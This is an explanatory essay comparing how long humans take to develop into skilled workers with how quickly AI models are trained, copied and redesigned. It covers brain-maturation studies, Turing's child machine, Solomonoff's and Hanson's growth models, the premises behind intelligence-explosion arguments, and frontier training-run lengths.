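# How fast AI systems can be built and copied compared with human development

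## What is being compared: growing up and building a machine

A person spends about nine months in the womb and then two or three decades becoming a skilled worker, and every new person has to start from the beginning. A company trains an artificial intelligence (AI) model once, over some months, and can then copy it like any other computer file. Since the 1960s, writers on AI have concluded from this contrast that machines could outpace people in both number and speed of improvement.

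How the speeds compare depends on which period of human development is set against which period of AI development. During childhood, a person's body grows, their brain develops and they receive a long education. Several organisations share the work of making an AI system. Researchers invent methods, manufacturers build chips, a developer trains the model and customers run it. Few of these steps correspond directly to a single stage of human life.

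### From conception to a working adult

Pregnancy is the most regular part of the human timetable. A study of 71 pregnancies, *Gestational length assignment based on last menstrual period, first trimester crown-rump length*, put the length at between 276.5 and 279 days, depending on the method of dating. (Obstetricians start counting about two weeks before conception, so the embryo itself has rather less time.)

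A newborn's brain is much smaller than an adult's but grows quickly. According to the review *Insights into the Brain*, the cortex, the folded outer layer, has 36% of its adult volume two weeks after birth, 72% at one year and 83% at two. Yet a two-year-old has almost none of an adult's skills, so brain size is a poor guide to how long a person takes to become capable.

Different brain tissues mature at different ages. Bethlehem, Seidlitz and colleagues (2022), in *Brain charts for the human lifespan*, pooled 123,984 MRI scans from 101,457 people to make growth charts like those paediatricians use for height. Cortical grey matter, which contains the bodies of nerve cells, peaks in volume at 5.9 years. The grey matter beneath the cortex peaks at 14.4 years, and the white matter, the fibres that connect distant regions, at 28.7. Within the cortex, the sensory regions peak before the frontal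 and temporal association areas. Brain activity develops in a similar order (Ahmad and Yap, 2026, *Multiscale brain development across the human lifespan*). The networks for movement and hearing are visible in scans of newborns, while those for higher functions are largely fragmentary at birth and join up over the first few years.

Mousley, Bethlehem and colleagues (2025) give the latest age for a mature brain in *Topological turning points across the human lifespan*. They analysed scans that trace nerve fibres in 3,802 people aged from zero to 90, and described the wiring at each age with a dozen measures from network mathematics, such as how few steps separate any two regions. They then compressed the measures that changed with age into a curve through three-dimensional space, repeated this 968 times with different settings, and recorded the ages at which the curve bent. The bends clustered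 around nine, 32, 66 and 83. The bend at 32 was the strongest, because the network becomes more integrated up to that age and less integrated afterwards.

The study labels the whole span from nine to 32 "adolescence", but it measured brain wiring, not competence, and many people fly airliners before they are 32. It also compared different people of different ages rather than following the same people over time. The turning points move somewhat with the type of curve fitted, and the authors limit the finding about adolescence to Western countries.

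Schooling fills much of the interval. In most rich countries children start school at five or six and finish at about 18. An engineering degree takes another three to five years, and an American graduate then usually needs about four years of supervised practice to get a professional engineer's licence, typically at 26 or later. An American physician spends four years at college, four at medical school and three to seven in residency (supervised hospital training), so independent practice starts at 29 at the earliest. Some of this time reflects convention rather than the pace of brain development. British students can enter medical school at 18 and hold a medical degree at 23, three years before their American counterparts.

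### Why childhood lasts so long

Biologists disagree about why humans take so long to grow up. This affects the comparison because a machine may have an equivalent to the years a child spends learning, but has no real equivalent to the years spent waiting for a body to grow.

One explanation is energy. *Metabolic costs and evolutionary implications of human brain development* (Kuzawa et al., 2014) combined existing PET scans, which show glucose uptake, with MRI scans to estimate how much fuel the brain burns from birth to adulthood. It found that the brain's share of the body's energy peaks in childhood, at 66% of resting metabolism and 43% of the daily energy requirement. Researchers had believed the peak came at birth, when the brain is largest relative to the body. Northwestern University's *A Long Childhood Feeds the Hungry Human Brain* (2014) places the peak at about age four and adds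 that a five-year-old's brain burns twice as much glucose as an adult's. Body growth is slowest at the same ages. Kuzawa and colleagues infer that a child does not have enough energy to grow a brain and a body at full speed together. The inference is plausible, but it rests on body growth slowing as the brain's glucose use rises, and a third factor could be driving both.

The rival explanation, embodied capital theory, holds that childhood is long because the richest human foods are hard to get and children need years to learn how. They consume more than they produce during those years, then make up for it as highly productive adults. *Foraging complexity and the evolution of childhood* (Pretelli, Ringen and Lew-Levy, 2022) tested the theory on published records of 714 children and adolescents in 28 societies. The average five-year-old brought in about 20% as much food as a 20-year-old, and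 the average ten-year-old about half as much. Young people gathered fruit as well as adults by adolescence, but their returns from hunting and digging up tubers were still rising, as the theory predicts.

Pretelli and colleagues acknowledge that their measure of skill combines knowledge, strength and size, so a ten-year-old's shortfall could reflect a smaller body as much as inexperience. The earlier research they cite is mixed. Returns from hunting large game peak several years after physical strength does, which suggests that experience matters. But Hadza children in Tanzania who had spent time away at boarding school did no worse on a foraging task, and one six-year-old Hadza reportedly collected 7,000 kilocalories of figs in a day.

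Even where learning is the bottleneck, much of the delay comes from having to do things in a certain order. *The Life History of Learning Subsistence Skills among Hadza and BaYaka Foragers* gives two examples. Children in the Okavango Delta need a certain strength and coordination before they can start practising how to process mongongo nuts, and a forager has to learn to climb before learning to cut honeycomb out of a tree.

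Other anthropologists think that learning was a benefit of long childhood, not its cause. *Evidence for the Adaptive Learning Function of Work and Work-Themed Play* describes their argument that where few adults die young, natural selection favours later maturity whether or not there is much to learn, and grandmothers help support children through the extra years. *Socioecology shapes child and adolescent time allocation* lists another possibility, that slow-growing children help their mothers, allowing them to have more offspring.

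The energy and learning explanations are at least compatible. *A model for brain life history evolution* combines them mathematically by modeling an individual who uses skill to get food from the environment and must feed the brain that maintains that skill. The model reproduces the main human life stages, and adult brains and bodies the size of ancient humans', without including social competition. This shows that the two pressures could have been enough to produce these traits, but doesn't establish that they did.

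Learning is probably a large part of why human development takes so long, but none of this work supports treating 20 years as the time that learning requires. Comparing a whole childhood with the training of a model therefore counts years of bodily growth as learning time.

### How fast the number of people grows

The world's population took 48 years to double from four billion in 1974 to eight billion in 2022, according to *A World of 8 Billion* (2022), from the United Nations' Department of Economic and Social Affairs. The previous doubling, from two billion in 1927, took 47 years, and the one before that took 123. According to *Weltbevölkerungstag*, a German news report from Rhein-Zeitung, the population is now about 8.3 billion and the UN projects that it will peak at about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, so another doubling is not expected.

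The human population could double in less than 48 years. The same news report gives the average number of children per woman as four in the mid-1970s and about 2.2 today, and cites projections that the populations of the Democratic Republic of Congo and Somalia will double in the 30 years to 2054. The global doubling time depends on how many children people have and how long they live, as well as how fast humans can reproduce. The population also includes infants, who will not join the skilled workforce for two decades. The global doubling time should be compared with the time it takes for the number of working AI systems to double, not the time needed to train one model.

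### Models, weights and copies

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) defines a model as a computer program that processes inputs to generate outputs. Current general-purpose models are neural networks, mathematical structures inspired by the brain in which many simple units pass numbers to one another. The strengths of the connections between units are the model's weights. After training, the weights hold what the model has learned, and a developer can store them as a file. People in the industry call the most capable models at a given time "frontier models".

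Training sets the model's weights. Language models handle text in tokens, which average about three quarters of an English word, so a 90,000-word book is roughly 120,000 tokens. In pretraining, the first and longest phase, the software predicts the next token in a passage, compares the prediction with the actual token, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this over an enormous body of text. Post-training then turns the result into a usable assistant, for instance by rewarding correct answers.

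The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines inference as the process in which an AI generates outputs from an input, applying what it learnt in training. The model's weights normally stay fixed during inference, whereas a human employee keeps learning on the job. Developers can also use more computing power on each problem during inference, which lets a model solve harder ones. The time a model takes on a task therefore depends partly on how much computing its user is willing to buy.

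The unit of computing work is the FLOP, or floating point operation: one piece of arithmetic, such as 3.5 × 7.1. *Data-Centric AI Governance* (2024) warns against confusing a total number of operations with operations per second. The total is like the length of a journey and the rate is like the speed of the car. "Compute" can mean either. The two fit together in a simple formula:

training time = total FLOP ÷ (number of chips × peak FLOP per second of each chip × share of peak speed achieved)

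A training run of 10²⁵ FLOP, the level that the European Union uses as a regulatory threshold, would take a single chip about 800 years if the chip could do 10¹⁵ operations a second at its peak and managed 40% of that in practice. Ten thousand such chips would finish in about 29 days, if adding chips did not lower the 40%. A developer can therefore shorten training by buying more hardware, up to a point, but a childhood cannot be shortened by dividing it among many children. The inputs to these calculations are often uncertain, because most well-known commercial developers do not publish their total training compute and outsiders have to estimate it.

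A "copy" of a model can mean a duplicate of its weights file or a running instance of the model, with its own task and working memory. The second meaning is the useful one for counting workers, because a file on a disk does no work. A running copy needs chips, and one stored set of weights can serve many copies at once. A copy that uses tools, such as a web browser or a code editor, to carry out a task of many steps is called an agent.

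### Five times that speed claims run together

A statement that machines develop faster than people may refer to any of five quite different durations.

| What one is timing | For people | For machines |
|---|---|---|
| Inventing the method | Evolution of the brain, then the slow build-up of teachable knowledge | Decades of research on neural networks and chips |
| Making the first of a kind | An upbringing, plus the time the first expert needs to work out the skill | A training run of some months |
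| Making one more | Another pregnancy and another two or three decades | Starting a copy on free chips |
| Doing a task | Minutes to years | Inference, at a speed that depends on the chips and the compute spent |
| Building the hardware | No separate step, since the body grows with the person | Building chip factories, data centres and power supplies |

People and AI models differ most in how long it takes to produce another expert once the first exists. The first surgeon to perform a new operation may spend years working it out. The next surgeon learns it sooner, but still needs a childhood, a medical degree and a residency before starting, so producing the second expert takes nearly as long as producing the first. An AI developer does the research and the training run only once, and each further copy of the model starts with everything that the training put into the weights.

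A thousand copies of a model can do more work than one and can check one another's results, but they all have the same weights as the original, so no single copy is more capable. To get a more capable model, the developer usually has to do more training.

Suppose a company wants one more software engineer. For illustration, assume that a person takes 22 years to get from birth to a degree, a suitable model takes six months to train, and a copy of it takes ten minutes to start. The person then takes 44 times as long as the training run and more than a million times as long as the copy. But the company would hire someone who is already educated, and if that takes three months, hiring takes about 13,000 times as long as starting a copy. If every available chip is busy and a new data centre takes two years to build, the human engineer starts work 21 months before the machine. And if nobody yet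 knows how to train a model that can do the job, there is no known training time to compare with the human's 22 years.

Each of these answers is correct for the two times it compares, but its ratio doesn't apply to other pairs. For example, the million-fold advantage in starting a copy isn't evidence of how soon a better model will arrive.

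## The argument for machine speed and what it assumes

The claim that machines can outpace people combines two ideas with separate histories. Machines could design better machines, ever faster, and the owner of a trained machine mind could copy it, so the copies would not need training of their own. Alan Turing (1950) used neither idea when he proposed building a machine that would learn like a child, so his estimates show how the problem looked without them.

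### Turing's child machine

Turing first estimated the labour needed to program a mind by hand. He thought a machine would need at most about a billion binary digits of storage to pass for a person in typed conversation. He wrote about a thousand digits of program a day. At that rate, sixty programmers working steadily for fifty years could finish the job, provided they discarded none of their work.

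Turing's alternative was to program a child's mind and then educate it. He hoped a newborn's brain was like a blank notebook, with so little mechanism that the program would be short. Experimenters would build one child machine, see how well it learned, alter it and try again. He compared this process with evolution. The machine's structure corresponded to hereditary material, the alterations to mutations, and the experimenter's judgement to natural selection. He expected experimenters to be quicker than evolution because they could trace the cause of a weakness and choose a change likely to fix it.

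Turing assumed, as a first approximation, that educating a learning machine would take about as much work as educating a human child. Electronic parts already ran about a thousand times faster than nerve cells, but he treated this as a margin of safety to absorb inefficiencies, not as a way to shorten the education. His discussion of learning machines also didn't mention copying a trained machine, which would remove the need to educate each later one.

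### Machines that design faster machines

The statistician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual task would also surpass them at designing machines, so it could build a better machine, which could build a better one still. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers distinguishes this from a "speed explosion", and either could happen without the other. In a speed explosion, machines design faster computers and then run on them, so they finish the next design sooner.

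Chalmers traces the speed explosion to the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, who put the feedback into two equations:

dc/dt = R·x

d(ln x)/dt = A·c

Here c is the size of the computer science community, people and machines together, with the human community counted as 1. The computing power that a dollar buys is x, which also starts at 1. R is the rate of spending on machine researchers, scaled so that R = 1 would buy the equivalent of the whole human community in a year at the starting price. In the first equation, spending adds researchers, and adds more of them as computing gets cheaper. In the second, computing gets cheaper at a rate proportional to the number of researchers. Solomonoff set A at 0.1733 so that the human community alone would double x every four years, the pace he assumed in 1985.

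Dividing the second equation by the first gives x in terms of c, and substituting the result into the first leaves a single equation:

dc/dt = A(c² − 1)/2 + R

In this equation, the growth of c depends on the square of its size, so c reaches infinity in a finite time, unlike a quantity that grows in proportion to its size. This takes a little over four and a half years with R = 1, about 11 years with R = 0.1, and more than 21 years with R = 0.01. Solomonoff thought R = 0.1 was realistic. He guessed that hardware with the power of one human brain cost ten million dollars in 1985. If the price halved every four years for forty years, ten thousand such machines would cost 100 million dollars in total, and spending ten million a year would give R = 0.1.

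He did not believe in the infinity. He wrote that infinities in science usually mean the equations have stopped applying, and that computing had kept getting cheaper only because engineers had repeatedly found radically new technologies, from vacuum tubes to integrated circuits. His more modest estimate was that the research community would grow a hundredfold within those 11 years. Even that estimate assumes that A is constant, so that each researcher adds the same percentage to the value of a dollar of computing, however much others have already discovered. It also assumes that money turns into working machines without delay.

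The effect of a delay is easiest to see in a shorter version of the argument, which Chalmers quotes from a 1996 article by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. Suppose that computing speed doubles with every two years of work, as the researchers experience time. Once the researchers are machines, the first doubling takes two calendar years, the second takes one, the third takes six months, and all the rest fit within four years of the start. Now add one calendar year per doubling to build each new generation of hardware, however fast the designers think. Ten doublings then take about 14 years instead of just under four, and speed settles into doubling about once a year. That is still very fast, but there is no explosion. (Yudkowsky has since marked the article obsolete.)

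Solomonoff's equations use the number of researchers, whereas Yudkowsky's version makes each researcher faster. The two are not interchangeable, because a thousand researchers can run a thousand experiments at once, but they can't do the second step of a proof before the first. Kaj Sotala's *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* (2012) makes the same point about processors with Amdahl's law. If a fraction f of a program can run in parallel, n processors speed it up by a factor of 1/((1 − f) + f/n). For a program that is 95% parallel, a thousand processors give a speed-up of less than 20.

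The argument that machines will become more intelligent, not just faster, needs a further assumption, which Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis: an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. He considers that this could fail if, for example, a 10% gain led to only a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. The total gain would then level off at about 21%. He thinks the thesis is plausible because small differences in design ability among people seem to produce large differences in what they design. But this impression is based on human inventors, and it doesn't settle how much harder each further improvement would be.

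### Workers that can be copied

In *If Uploads Come First*, the economist Robin Hanson (1994) argued that a population explosion could happen without any improvement in intelligence. He imagined engineers scanning a person's brain and simulating its small parts on a computer, without understanding how the whole brain thinks. The resulting "upload" would behave like the original person, and its owner could copy it.

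His example is an upload who works as a contract lawyer and agrees to be copied whenever the new copy could earn a life worth living. An investor lends the copy the price of its computer brain and body, and the copy repays the loan from its wages. Copies multiply until contract lawyers' wages fall to the lowest that any such upload will accept. By then, a large share of contract lawyers may be copies of one person. The copies need no upbringing or professional training, so their number can grow as fast as factories can make their hardware, if someone pays for it and the law allows it. Gizmodo's *What Will Life Be Like When Digital Brains Outnumber Humans* quotes his later, bolder suggestion to train one good lawyer and make a billion copies.

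An upload is mature from the start because the person it copies has already had a childhood and a career. An AI model has only its training, so Hanson's argument applies to AI models only if training can replace both.

Sotala extended the contrast between raising a child and copying a mind to digital minds of any kind, and put the cost of raising a child to 18 in the United States at between $216,000 and $252,000. Copying a digital mind is very quick, and the only cost is access to the hardware that runs it.

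In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) ask what people would owe to digital minds that could come to outnumber them. They argue that population changes that would take humans several centuries could happen within a fraction of one lifetime. The world's population last doubled in 48 years, and at that rate it would double about six times in three centuries. To fit six doublings into 20 years, the number of digital minds would have to double only about every three years. Copying a file takes far less time than that, so the claim depends on whether the supply of hardware, or the efficiency with which it runs minds, can grow that fast.

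More minds could also mean faster progress. Holden Karnofsky's essay series *The Most Important Century*, published on Cold Takes, describes a loop that he thinks may have driven economic growth for most of history, in which more people have more ideas, ideas raise output, and higher output feeds more people. The loop broke when richer families began to have fewer children. It would be slow to restart because children are also expensive and take years to mature. Karnofsky argues that a machine that instantly duplicated adults would restore the loop and could make the world economy double every year or even every month. He adds that progress speeds up only if the population grows faster than new ideas become harder to find, a condition that Solomonoff's equations lack.

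### Five premises

Taken together, these texts yield an argument with five premises:

1. The developer pays for training once, however many copies it makes.
2. Copies are exact and cheap.
3. The hardware to run the copies exists, or manufacturers can make it quickly.
4. A copy arrives as a mature worker.
5. Redesigning the machine takes less time than a human generation.

The first four support the conclusion that machines could increase in number faster than people, and the fifth that they could improve faster.

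Solomonoff stated the first premise, that the first very intelligent machine costs a great deal to train but the next costs very little, because its owner can copy the first machine's memory into it. If every machine needed its own training, a thousand machine workers would require a thousand training runs. Machines would then have to be trained one by one, as people are, though each would take months rather than decades.

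Training happens only once, but it takes a lot of computing power. Epoch AI's *Train once, deploy many*, by Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), notes that frontier models commonly train on tens of thousands of chips, while each running copy needs only a few dozen. If a training run takes 30,000 chips for 90 days and each copy needs 30, the run uses as much chip time as a thousand copies working for 90 days. That is a small overhead when spread over a hundred thousand copies, but if the developer has work for only ten, they would have to run for almost 25 years to use as much chip time as the training did. Chips used for training also can't run copies at the same time. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, includes this trade-off by assuming that training takes a fixed amount of computing power, however many copies run.

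Paying for training only once brings a further advantage to a developer with enough work for its copies. Erdil and Besiroglu model output as proportional to I × Tᶜ, where I is the compute spent on running copies, T is the compute spent on training, and c measures how much running compute a better-trained model saves. They put c at around 1, with substantial uncertainty. If c is 1, doubling both kinds of compute would quadruple output, because the developer would have twice as much compute for running copies and each unit of it would do twice as much work. The relation holds only over a limited range and leaves out the fall in prices as AI output rises.

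The second premise is the safest, since copying files exactly is routine. If each copy lost some of the original's skill, developers would have to test and retrain copies one by one. Copies need not be as cheap as the premise says, since the duplicating machine in Cold Takes charges a noticeable price per copy and still produces explosive growth. Exact copying also has a drawback, as Hanson expected a large family of copies to do worse in creative trades because its members would think alike. He did see advantages in standardised work such as contract law.

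If the third premise fails, existing chips limit how many copies can run at once. Every author who wrote about copying recognized this. Shulman and Bostrom say that software is easy and quick to reproduce "provided computer hardware is available", and Sotala concludes that the advantage of copying depends on having enough hardware for many minds. He also shows that the number of copies depends heavily on how much computing power each mind needs, which is unknown. He imagines a digital mind that spreads by hacking 350,000 computers, the size of the largest such network he had seen reported, each a hundred times more powerful than a computer of 2012. If the mind needs 10¹³ FLOP per second, these machines can run about 12,000 copies. But he also cites 10¹⁸ as the low end of one estimate for an upload, and at that figure they could not run even one.

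Shulman and Bostrom add that manufacturers can build hardware rapidly as long as the hardware's output covers the cost of making it. Profit gives companies a reason to build a chip factory, but even a factory that would repay its cost many times over can take years to build.

The fourth premise is Hanson's central one, and he also gives the best reason to doubt it. He writes that every job is somewhat different and that people learn most jobs mainly by watching and working with colleagues. If copies arrive without that knowledge, a company that starts ten thousand of them gets ten thousand capable novices. If the missing skill is general, such as how to audit accounts, one copy can learn it and the developer can pass it on to the rest. But if it concerns one firm's customers or one factory's machines, each workplace has to teach its own copies, and fast copying doesn't speed that up.

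The fifth premise matters only for improvement. Hanson's uploads multiply even though nobody in his scenario knows how to design a better mind. If the premise were false, there could still be billions of machine workers, but with fixed abilities. Chalmers explains why the premise might hold for machines when it does not hold for people. He calls a method of making minds "extendible" if improving the method produces more intelligent minds. Biological reproduction is not obviously extendible. Neither is brain emulation, because beyond a certain point a more accurate simulation is still a simulation of the same brain. Machine learning probably is extendible, because developers can improve the learning method or run it for longer.

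As stated, the fifth premise is also much weaker than the claim that there will be a speed explosion. A redesign every ten years would satisfy it, whereas Yudkowsky's version requires each redesign to take half as long as the one before. Even if redesigns came at a steady pace, improvements would spread faster among machines than among people. Shulman and Bostrom point out that the owner of a digital mind can delete it and immediately run the newest edition on the same hardware. A better way of teaching children takes several decades to reach the whole workforce, because everyone taught the old way has to retire first.

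None of the five premises covers how long people will take to build the first machine capable of the work. The later authors mostly measure time from when that machine exists, and their forecasts of its arrival are far less precise than their forecasts of what follows. Solomonoff calculated to two decimal places when his model would reach infinity, but allowed anything from one to 50 years for a general theory of problem solving, the step he thought most likely to cause delay.

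### One more copy against a whole upbringing

Sotala compares everything it takes to develop a person with what it takes to copy a finished machine. Critics of AI's electricity use often do the reverse. *AI energy efficiency comparisons unfair, bleats Sam Altman* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive complained in February 2026 that people compare the energy needed to train a model with what a human uses to answer one question. He replied that it also takes a lot of energy to train a human, who needs 20 years of life and all the food eaten in that time. *Sam Altman gets defensive about AI’s massive electricity usage* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that he preferred to compare a trained model answering a query with a person answering the same one. Industry leaders and sustainability advocates criticized his remarks, according to *Altman’s AI Energy Comparison to Human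 Development Draws Flak* (MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, 2026).

Altman's preferred comparison is fair for the cost of doing a task. But it leaves out the development of both AI systems and humans, so it can't show how quickly either kind of worker can be added.

For that purpose, Sotala's contrast is fair in one respect, because only people have to repeat their whole development. But the machine's side of the comparison should include the copy's share of the training run and the chips it will run on, which do for it roughly what a body does for a person. Parents also don't raise children only to supply labour, so counting the whole cost of a childhood as the cost of producing a worker is an overestimate.

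Raising an adult takes two decades, but childhoods overlap, so more than 100 million people turn 20 every year. The delay still makes human development slow to respond to new needs. If demand for some skill doubles this year, extra births won't help for two decades, and retraining adults can take years. Copies of a model that already has the skill could meet the demand as soon as chips were free. Copying therefore has the greatest advantage over upbringing when needs change suddenly and hardware is idle, and the advantage shrinks when every chip is in use.

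### One training run against a childhood with a long ancestry

The other disputed comparison is between a training run lasting months and a childhood lasting 20 years. Altman thought this one, too, left out part of the human side, because a person's abilities also depend on the 100 billion people who have ever lived, who learned to avoid predators and worked out science.

If evolution and inherited knowledge count towards the time it takes to make a person, then the decades of research behind a model and the human writing it learns from must count towards the time it takes to make the model. Altman's 100 billion ancestors therefore count towards both, and adding them only to the human total makes the machine look quicker to make than it is.

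Turing's scheme offers a fairer comparison. He compared evolution to the experimenters' search for a good child machine, and childhood to the machine's subsequent education. On that reading, a training run corresponds to a childhood, and the research that produced the training method corresponds to evolution. The match is imperfect because a newborn's brain may have more built-in structure than an untrained network, in which case training must also supply some of what evolution gave the brain.

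Evolution also meets the first premise in a sense, because the human genome evolved once and every child receives a nearly complete copy at conception. But parents can't copy what they have learned into a child, whereas a developer can copy both a model's design and the results of its training. This difference remains whether or not our ancestors' evolution is counted as part of human development.

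## How long it takes to build a new frontier model

The argument for machine speed depends on redesigning a machine in less time than a human generation. AI developers easily meet that condition. They have typically pretrained frontier models in about three months, and in the second half of 2026 the leading companies released new versions every couple of months. Building a new model from scratch takes longer than pretraining it, because it also involves research beforehand and post-training and testing afterwards. The time between releases doesn't measure this either, since a new version may be an existing model with further training.

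### The steps before and after pretraining

A developer starts with research and small experiments, testing new methods on small models because a flaw in a full-size run can waste months of work by tens of thousands of chips. Transformer's October 2025 article *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, calls these experiments essential before a company commits to a long and costly run. The article also gives xAI's Grok 4 as a possible example of what happens when a company skimps on them. xAI pretrained it on more data than any earlier model, yet it was not markedly better than smaller rivals, and some observers suspect that it lacked their improvements in method.

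The research behind a model has no clear starting date, because each project builds on earlier ones. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and its announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, credited "years of research" as well as large bets on pretraining. That research also contributed to the company's other models, so not all of those years should be counted as time spent on this one.

The developer also has to collect text and code for training, filter it and decide how much of each kind to include. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, expects some future gains to come from choices such as how much code to use. Developers rarely say how long data preparation takes. They can do much of it while the previous model is still training, so it need not lengthen the gap between models.

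In a 2024 interview reported in The Decoder's *Anthropic delays next-gen AI model Opus 3.5 with no new timeline*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described how a new model goes through pretraining, post-training and testing. Pretraining alone can take months. In post-training, people score the model's answers so that further training can improve them. The company then tests the model, often with safety organisations in the United States and Britain.

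There are few published timings for these later stages. Epoch AI notes that weeks or months often pass between the end of training and the public announcement. The release can also be slow. According to the AI commentator thezvi's *GPT-5.6*, OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6 in late June 2026 and planned to roll it out over several weeks, at first only to users the White House had approved. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, Amodei has written that Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026. That delay of about four months is longer than most frontier developers are known to have spent on pretraining.

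If pretraining takes three months and the remaining work takes one to four, a model reaches the public roughly four to seven months after pretraining starts. Finding a problem late can delay the release further. On 28 September 2026, for example, OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra after its own researchers raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

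### How long pretraining takes

Researchers know most about the length of the pretraining stage. Epoch AI has compiled training times for notable models since 2010, including these large language models:

| Model | Published | Training compute (FLOP) | Training time (days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 3.1 × 10²³ | 15 |
| PaLM | April 2022 | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 64 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 95 |
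| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | December 2023 | 5.0 × 10²⁵ | 100 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 89 |
| Grok 3 | February 2025 | 3.5 × 10²⁶ | 90 |

Epoch AI studied 38 language models published since 2020, each among the five largest by training compute when it came out. Training time grew by a factor of about 1.4 a year (90% confidence interval 1.3 to 1.5). Among notable models of all kinds since 2010, it grew by a factor of only 1.2 a year.

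All of the growth in training time in the table comes before 2024. GPT-4 took six times as long to train as GPT-3, but Grok 3 took slightly less time than GPT-4 while using about 17 times as much compute. xAI got the extra compute by using more and faster chips. Some developers with less computing power have trained for longer. The Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi spent 180 days on Falcon-180B in 2023, and LG spent 133 days on EXAONE 4.0 in 2025. Epoch AI's list of training times ends in July 2025, so the figure of about three months comes from models that newer ones have since overtaken.

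The length of a pretraining run is partly a business decision, because a company could shorten the run by using more of its chips but also needs them for other work. The data analyst Josh You told Transformer that OpenAI had around 500,000 AI chips at the start of 2025. He estimated that a run of 10²⁷ FLOP, about 50 times the compute of GPT-4, would have occupied around half of them for three months. OpenAI also needed those chips to serve customers and run the experiments that improve its methods.

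### The longest run worth doing

A developer could also train for much longer on fewer chips, but chips and training methods improve during a very long run, so a competitor that starts later can overtake the developer. *The longest training run* (Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2022) uses this to calculate an upper limit on how long a run should last.

They imagine a developer with a fixed budget who wants the best possible model by a deadline T. The developer chooses a starting time S, buys chips at that moment and trains until the deadline. Suppose that better hardware and better methods together raise the useful training a dollar buys at a rate g, compounding continuously. The total useful training is then

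F = F₀ · e^(gS) · (T − S)

where F₀ is how much useful training a dollar's worth of chips did per year at the outset. Starting later increases the middle term, because the chips and methods are better, and decreases the last one, because less time remains. The best starting time is where the derivative is zero:

dF/dS = F₀ · e^(gS) · [g(T − S) − 1] = 0, so T − S = 1/g

The best length is 1/g, and it doesn't depend on the budget or the deadline.

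Epoch AI estimates that better hardware multiplies the computing available per dollar by 1.35 each year, and that algorithmic progress lets a developer match this year's result next year with a third of the compute. As continuous annual rates, these are ln 1.35 = 0.30 and ln 3 = 1.10, which add up to g = 1.40 per year. The longest worthwhile run is therefore 1/1.40 = 0.71 years, or about 8.6 months.

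With two years left before the deadline, the developer should wait, because one more day improves chips and methods by about 0.38% and uses up 0.14% of the remaining time. With 8.6 months left, a day's wait uses up about 0.38% of the remaining time, which cancels the improvement, so the developer should start.

Most of the uncertainty comes from algorithmic progress, which Epoch AI estimates at a factor of two to six a year. At a factor of two, the limit would be about 12 months, and at a factor of six, it would be less than six months. Allowing for uncertainty in hardware too, Epoch AI gives a range of 6.1 to 14.2 months. Sevilla and colleagues originally used a slower rate of about 1.7 times a year, based on work on image recognition that found a 44-fold gain in seven years. That gave a limit of 1.2 years, compared with 3.6 years if there were no algorithmic progress. Faster research makes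 long runs less worthwhile, so the limit would shorten if AI systems sped up the research.

The limit also depends on how quickly the developer's budget is growing. A fast-growing budget gives the developer another reason to wait, and with the 2022 rates it lowers the limit from 1.2 years to 6.5 months. But a developer who can add newly bought chips during the run doesn't have to wait for the money. Sevilla and colleagues added that case in May 2026 and calculated a limit of 10.2 months.

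With g at 1.40, the ideal training run lasts 8.6 months. A run of six months or a year achieves about 94% as much, but a three-month run achieves only about two thirds as much. Many frontier developers have trained for about three months, so they must be considering something that the formula leaves out.

A group of students reached a similar conclusion in 2023 when they tested the model against 95 past training runs. On average, the chips were about two and a half years out of date and gave roughly half as much computing per dollar as the best available. Longer runs got much more computing per dollar than shorter ones, which suggests that developers could have gained by training for longer. The students pointed out that new chips arrive every year or two, so a developer who waits three months will usually buy the same ones. The model also counts the whole price of the chips against one run,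 although the owner can keep using them or rent them out. The students concluded that the model doesn't describe how developers choose the length of a run, but most of its upper limits remain plausible.

More recent data support the point about old chips. Epoch AI looked at five chip designs, all from the Nvidia V100 onwards, that developers have stopped using for frontier training. The median time between a design's release and the last frontier model trained on it was 3.9 years. Sevilla and colleagues had already argued that developers need not follow the formula deliberately, because if many companies start runs at different times, the one whose run is closest to the best length will train the largest model for its money. This is a good reason not to expect two-year runs from leading developers, but it doesn't explain why their runs have been so much shorter than the limit. The formula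 ignores the customers and attention a company gains by releasing its model sooner.

Epoch AI projects that the trend in training times will reach the limit of 8.6 months around May 2027, though the date could be anywhere from August 2025 to September 2029. If training times grew 1.4 times a year from Grok 3's 90 days, rather than from the fitted trend, they would reach the limit in about April 2028.

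### New releases and new pretraining runs

Companies release models more often than these durations suggest. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was on sale by early July 2026, when The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol nearly matches Fable 5 on aggregated benchmarks* compared it with its rivals. GPT-6 Astra followed about two months later, and GPT-6.2 Astra was out by November. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, then Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 seven weeks later, on 9 November. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. They share a version number, so they are probably variants of one generation rather than separate projects.

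A company can release a model every two months even if each takes six months to make. It can develop several at once, just as many children grow up at the same time. Or it can skip pretraining and give an existing model more post-training. This is quicker, but the new version has the same underlying knowledge as the old one.

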